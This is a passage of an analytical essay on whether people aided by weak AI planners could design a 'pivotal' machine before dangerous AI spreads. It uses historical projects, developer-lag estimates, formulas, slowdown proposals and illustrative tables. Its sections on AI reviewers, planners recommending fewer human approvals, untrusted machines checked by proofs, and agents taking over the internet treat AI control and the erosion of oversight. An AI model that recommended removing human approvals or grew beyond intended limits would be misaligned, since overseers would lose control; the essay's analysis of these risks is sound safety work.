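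Europa also complicates the hypothesis. Its first stage was an adapted British missile, so a good part of the design already existed, but the countries still couldn't join the stages. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the American Atlas missile used engines and other systems that earlier programmes had developed almost to their final form, while Titan and Minuteman required much more design of the system as a whole. If the hypothesis is right, Atlas should have needed fewer integration choices, but a fair comparison would have to allow for differences in funding, urgency and experience.

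The Manhattan Project is more encouraging for human-led joining. The atomic bomb was a new kind of device, and the US built it within about three years. Johnson writes that General Leslie Groves ran the project with a staff of three and made the major decisions with a small committee. The project pursued two bomb designs and three methods of producing nuclear material at the same time. When tests in spring 1944 showed that one design wouldn't work with plutonium, a team was already working on the alternative. The project avoided some delay by paying for work it might not need. It also had an enormous workforce, and physicists already understood the chain reaction the bomb relied on.

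All these projects are well known because something about them was impressive or embarrassing, so they can't show how often human-led joining succeeds. Their counts aren't comparable, since analyzing a change to a spacecraft might take weeks and refuting an implication might take a fraction of a second. Participants supplied much of the evidence on Apollo, the mathematics project and Bun. None of the projects tested whether people could find a flaw that a more capable designer had deliberately hidden among the parts.

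A successful AI-assisted hardware or scientific design could refute the hypothesis. The design would need a new architecture, with no earlier version to copy and no program able to settle most of the choices. People would have to join the parts within weeks, and the finished machine or experiment would have to work in the real world. The Bun port, the only one of these cases from 2026, doesn't meet the requirement for a new architecture. A convincing report would also include the number of failed attempts and the hours people spent on them, since a project that looks fast may have begun with years of unsuccessful designs.

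## Whether the work fits into the acute risk period

The Bun port took 11 days to merge, and Apollo took about eight years to reach the Moon. A design project that took as long as Apollo would be no use if a careless group could build a world-destroying AI in two years. So human-led joining has to finish before a deadline that people can only estimate roughly, and nobody has counted how many choices it would involve.

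### How long the window might be

In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading group becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Elsewhere in the essay, a rival catches up after six months, and he describes a pivotal act as one that stops somebody else from destroying the world "in six months or three years". He gives no calculation for these numbers.

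Measured lags between AI developers point to the short end of that range. The research group Epoch AI compares the best closed models with the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Since January 2026, the open models have been an average of four months behind on an index that combines many tests. The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. The furniture test is closer to machine design than the general index is, but it covers only three pieces of furniture.

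A follower's lag also depends on how much it can learn from the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. The estimate starts from the top US companies' computing power, which is about 16 times that of the Chinese ones and should give them a lead of about 13 months. Training on the outputs of American models seems to close about half of that gap. A leading group that kept its best models and methods to itself might therefore have about twice as long as the measured lag suggests.

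These are lags in what models can do now. If AI research speeds up threefold for everyone, a follower who is six months behind needs only two months to cover the same ground. If only the leader's research speeds up, the gap grows. Forecasts of automated AI research therefore affect estimates of both when the window opens and how long it lasts.

Most of the people making these forecasts work at the companies concerned. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years. Fortune (2026) noted that he had been largely accurate about the arrival of certain capabilities but less so about their effects. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The 1,171 employees of AI companies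 who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) were more cautious, writing that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research but that it is hard to predict how much this will speed up progress.

The project can start before the leader's AI is dangerous, because human-led joining uses systems too weak to destroy the world. Yudkowsky counts the available time from when the leading group can do that, so if adequate weak systems exist a year earlier, the project gains a year. He would answer that systems so weak can't help enough. There may also be little time left to prepare. In September, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That falls far short of destroying the world, but a group that still has to recruit its engineers should take that timeline seriously.

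### Two lower bounds

A project that works five days a week has about 250 working days a year, or 125 in six months and 500 in two years. Two formulas give the least time the choices can take.

To get through the total volume of choices, people need at least

N·t/((1 − ρ)·P·h) working days,

where N is the number of original choices, t is the hours one person spends on each, P is the number of people, and h is the hours a day that each of them can spend on choices. As before, ρ is the average number of choices that settling one reopens. Take 10,000 choices of half an hour each and 50 people who work on them for six hours a day. The volume then takes 17 days if ρ is 0, and 167 days if ρ is 0.9. These people settle 600 choices a day between them, which is twelve times the throughput of 50 a day assumed at the start.

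To get through the longest chain of choices, the project needs at least

D·τ/H working days.

D is the serial depth, and τ (tau) is the turnaround, the number of hours from when people can start on one choice until they can start on the next, including preparing the options, deciding and testing. H is the number of hours a day during which the chain advances. With 2,000 choices in the chain, a two-hour turnaround and an eight-hour day, the chain takes 500 days however many people the project hires.

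The work takes at least as long as the larger of the two results. It takes at most about their sum, 517 days here, if there is no rework, nobody sits idle while a choice is waiting, and test equipment never runs short. Rework within the chain adds time. If people had to make half of the 2,000 choices twice, one after another, the depth result would rise to 750 days.

All these inputs are illustrative, and some of them matter much more than others:

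| Change to the inputs | Volume, ρ = 0 (days) | Volume, ρ = 0.9 (days) | Depth (days) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 17 | 167 | 500 |
| 100,000 choices, same longest chain | 167 | 1,667 | 500 |
| Seven careful readings of 18 minutes for every choice | 70 | 700 | 500 |
| 500 people | 2 | 17 | 500 |
| Longest chain of 200 choices | 17 | 167 | 50 |
| 100 choices in the chain each wait three days for a test | 17 | 167 | 775 |

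The seven readings leave depth unchanged only if the readers work at the same time. The earlier estimate was that it takes seven readings to have a roughly even chance of a design without serious errors, so 70 days is a fairer figure than 17 for a project that can tolerate few mistakes.

Since nobody knows N or D for a pivotal machine, it is more useful to turn the question round and ask how much would fit. This table keeps the 50 people and assumes that ρ is 0.9:

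| Window | Choices that fit | Longest chain, two-hour turnaround | Longest chain, one-day turnaround | Longest chain, one-week turnaround |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 months | 5,000 | 333 | 83 | 17 |
| 6 months | 7,500 | 500 | 125 | 25 |
| 13 months | 16,250 | 1,083 | 271 | 54 |
| 2 years | 30,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 100 |

A two-hour turnaround is realistic for software and for parts that engineers can simulate well. For physical parts, even a week may be optimistic. An engineer in a debate about pivotal acts pointed out that standard electronic components normally take 12 to 15 weeks to arrive in the quantities a factory needs, and up to a year during a shortage. He also expected any new machine to fail when first built. Waiting 13 weeks for each of three prototypes takes 39 weeks, which is longer than the six-month window even without counting the time people spend making choices.

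An AI coordinator would have to wait for the same components as a human one. The more of the schedule deliveries and tests take up, the less a project gains by replacing its people with AI, unless the AI's better foresight means the project needs fewer prototypes.

Better estimates of N and D are possible, but hardly anyone is working on them. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), people have thought hard about how good AI might become and very little about how hard particular technologies are to develop. It quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman agents to develop things like molecular nanotechnology "a year or two into this process". If even those agents need that long, and the pivotal machine must be a technology of that kind, people working with weak planners would need a very large head start.

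Epoch AI proposes choosing a specific technology, stating what the AIs can do, and estimating the time or resources they would need. It knows of only one public example, Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that robots could build and that might double in size within weeks. Such work can succeed long before the technology exists. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before a rocket got there. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples to make this point. Someone could use the same method for human-led joining by sketching a candidate machine, listing its main interfaces, and counting the choices and the longest chain. Even a crude count would be better than the figures of 10,000 and 2,000, which are made up.

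### Ways to go faster, and what they hand back to machines

Hiring more people still leaves humans doing the search. It cuts the time needed for the volume of work almost in proportion, as long as the new people know enough about the design, but it doesn't cut the time needed for depth, which shifts do reduce. If three crews keep the chain moving day and night and lose an hour at each handover, H rises from 8 to 21 and a chain of 2,000 choices takes 190 days instead of 500. Players in the programming relay spent most of some turns reading other people's notes, so one hour may be too little for a crew that has to know the whole machine.

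A project can also use its plentiful AI labour to prepare for choices before people reach them. Suppose people spend half an hour of the two-hour turnaround choosing from 8 options, and AI systems spend the rest preparing the next 8. Preparation takes as long as three choices, so the systems must work three choices ahead to avoid any waiting. They must then prepare 8³ = 512 menus for each one that people use. This wastes nearly all of their work, but it cuts the turnaround to half an hour. Depth then takes 125 days with one crew and 48 with three. People still make every choice, so the AI systems gain no control beyond what menu-makers always have. The method stops being practical when each menu depends on a physical test, because the project would have to build 512 sets of prototypes.

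These two measures bring the illustrative chain well inside six months. The ones that remain save time by letting people decide less, and their price is easiest to see for larger steps. Suppose that machines group the two-way choices into packages and offer people 8 packages at each step. Someone who picks one of 8 supplies 3 bits of selection, while a package of ten two-way choices needs 10. If the turnaround stays at two hours, the trade looks like this:

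| Two-way choices in a package | Steps in the longest chain | Depth (days) | Share of the selecting done by machines |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2,000 | 500 | none |
| 10 | 200 | 50 | 70% |
| 100 | 20 | 5 | 97% |

The turnaround stays at two hours only if people can judge a package faster than they could judge each choice inside it. Sometimes they can, as with the new motor and battery in the earlier example. But without a quick test of the whole package, people either take as long as before or stop checking properly.

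AI reviewers could approve routine choices and pass only one in ten to people. People would then spend 50 days on their 200 choices in the chain. If the reviewers needed a minute for each of the other 1,800, they would add 30 hours. How much of the search this returns to machines depends on what the reviewers decide. Checking whether two parts fit together, like Europa's connecting rings, takes almost no ability. Deciding whether a stronger motor is worth its extra weight is the coordinator's job, so a reviewer that does this well for thousands of parts is acting as the coordinator. Reviewers would also miss some errors in choices that people never see.

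A weak planner could help by suggesting a better order for the choices, so people reopen fewer of them. If that cut ρ from 0.9 to 0.45, the volume would fall from 167 days to 30. This takes little foresight, so it is among the less risky ways to save time. The risk grows if people let the planner look further ahead, as the MONA grid experiment showed.

*Tools want to become agents* describes a related danger that needs no hidden goal. When someone asks an AI for the best way to use the available resources, the AI is itself one of those resources and is uniquely good at many things, so the best plan may be to let it do more. In a project with people at every step, the fastest schedule is one with fewer people, and a planner that recommends this has answered the question correctly. The project can make human approval a fixed requirement, but its leaders must still decide, as the deadline approaches,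 whether each approval is worth the delay.

Formal proofs could let people leave most of the search to a strong, untrusted machine and still check its designs quickly. An automatic checker such as Lean would verify the proofs, so people would read only the specification a design has to meet. If 80 percent of the 10,000 choices became provable this way, people would have 2,000 left, plus the work of writing the specifications. Dalrymple's proposal relies on this arrangement. It is a respectable answer to the relocated-optimization objection, but it abandons the idea that people and weak planners can do the search themselves. For a physical machine, the proof also covers only the engineers' model of the world, and improving that model requires experiments, which take time.

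### Competitors who remove the people

Even a project that could finish on time might remove people from the process along the way because somebody decides they are too slow. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that this usually happens. A tool AI gives people information and leaves the action to them, while an agent AI acts by itself. Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a process helps less and less, because the other parts take up a growing share of the total time. If a person accounts for half of the delay in a share-trading system, better software can make the system at most twice as fast.

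Human-led joining causes a larger relative delay as AI gets faster. Suppose a design takes 100 days of machine work and 100 days of human choices, with no overlap. That project takes 200 days, while a rival whose AI makes the choices instantly takes 100. If the machines become ten times faster and the people work at the same speed, the project takes 110 days and the rival takes 10. The project with people used to take twice as long as the rival, and now takes 11 times as long.

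In advanced chess, where people play with the help of programs, the human contribution shrank over time. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the program suggested, but they still added a lot to its strength. By about 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute little beyond preparing openings. Human-led joining resembles the middle stage, which lasted roughly ten years in chess. A project that deliberately keeps its planners weak could stay in that stage, since its people would still have knowledge the planners lack, but its rivals wouldn't have the same reason to keep theirs weak.

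According to Gwern, no one decided to remove people from military drone operations. The US Air Force couldn't recruit and keep enough pilots to oversee its growing fleet, and there were signs that the pilots it had were starting to give approval without real scrutiny. Review weakened in a similar way at the software company where silent approvals doubled under a target for output. A design project with a deadline of months would put far more pressure on its reviewers than either of these did.

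Gwern also argues that agents are better at thinking as well as acting, because an AI that can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which experiment to run learns more from the same effort. An agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions, so with enough experience it should never do worse. Someone who works in high-frequency trading replied that his industry runs some of the most autonomous programs but tightly limits what they can do. He saw many possibilities between an AI that only gives advice and one that pursues a goal without restriction, and most of the actions on Gwern's list, such as adjusting the settings of its own training, didn't seem dangerous to him. His view suits human-led joining fairly well, since a planner could choose its own simulations and bench tests while people keep the integration choices. But letting the planner adjust its own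 training would make it harder to be sure that it stays weak.

The commercial pressure is still real. *Aren't AIs just tools?* points out that companies are trying to make their AIs more like agents because customers want it, and *Pacing the Frontier* describes companies and countries as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". But a firm loses money every day that it is slower than its rivals. A pivotal project has to finish only once, so it does no worse by taking 110 days than by taking 10, unless the deadline falls in between. Rivals who take people out of AI research itself are the greater danger, because they bring the deadline forward for everyone.

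### A smaller task or a longer window

Both bounds are lower for a smaller task. People could design a machine with a longest chain of 500 choices instead of 2,000 within six months, even with one crew and a two-hour turnaround. Yudkowsky's claim that there are no weak pivotal acts implies that a task this small would not end the acute risk period, but it might still lengthen the period. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI development deliberately. Some of those tools are machines that someone has to design, and one might be a tamper-proof device that shows inspectors what a data centre's chips are doing. If people could design it in 125 days, and an agreement that relied on it added a year, the project would have gained more time than it took. However, this would depend on governments reaching such an agreement, whereas burning all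 GPUs would not.

A slowdown in AI development may also lengthen the window, without any new machine. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that slowing down might give "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability". He wanted that time for making AI safer, but a design project could use it too. One extra year would extend a six-month window to 375 working days, and two would extend it to 625. The illustrative 500-day chain would therefore need a slowdown that adds about a year and a half.

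Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. Governments were less keen. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea and that China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei himself insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the US and its allies, and he backs restrictions on the chips China can buy.

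ChinaTalk thinks the US could slow down alone without losing its lead. If American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, so the US lead might hardly change. That would also help a careful project, because its closest followers would slow down too. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* likewise suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, though the group's larger plan is international.

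The specific delays adopted or proposed so far are much shorter than a year. In November, Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and proposed a law that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic put off the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. It also reports that the proposed law would make companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve later ones, and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this wait for work on new capabilities.

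Six weeks is 30 working days, enough for 120 more choices in a chain with a two-hour turnaround. The legal waiting period could matter more, since it would apply again to each significantly stronger model. If a dangerous AI is four such models away, the waits add 8 to 12 months, provided every developer obeys and research with the older models achieves little in the meantime. If each wait were 14 days, the four would add less than two months. Zvi doubts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that tests and audits would be strong enough, and notes that the companies haven't given outside evaluators the full employee-like access they promised.

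OpenAI has proposed a ceiling on how far AI may surpass people, to be raised in steps as safety methods improve. If the ceiling held everywhere and stayed below the dangerous level, it would remove the deadline, but UA.News notes that OpenAI doesn't explain what would happen to a company that exceeded it. Yudkowsky argues in the MIRI essay that restraint by the powerful actors only delays the deadline, because weaker and weaker groups become able to build AGI unless hardware and software progress both stop worldwide. A delay would still help a project that needs a fixed number of days, but only if the project is already under way when the delay begins.
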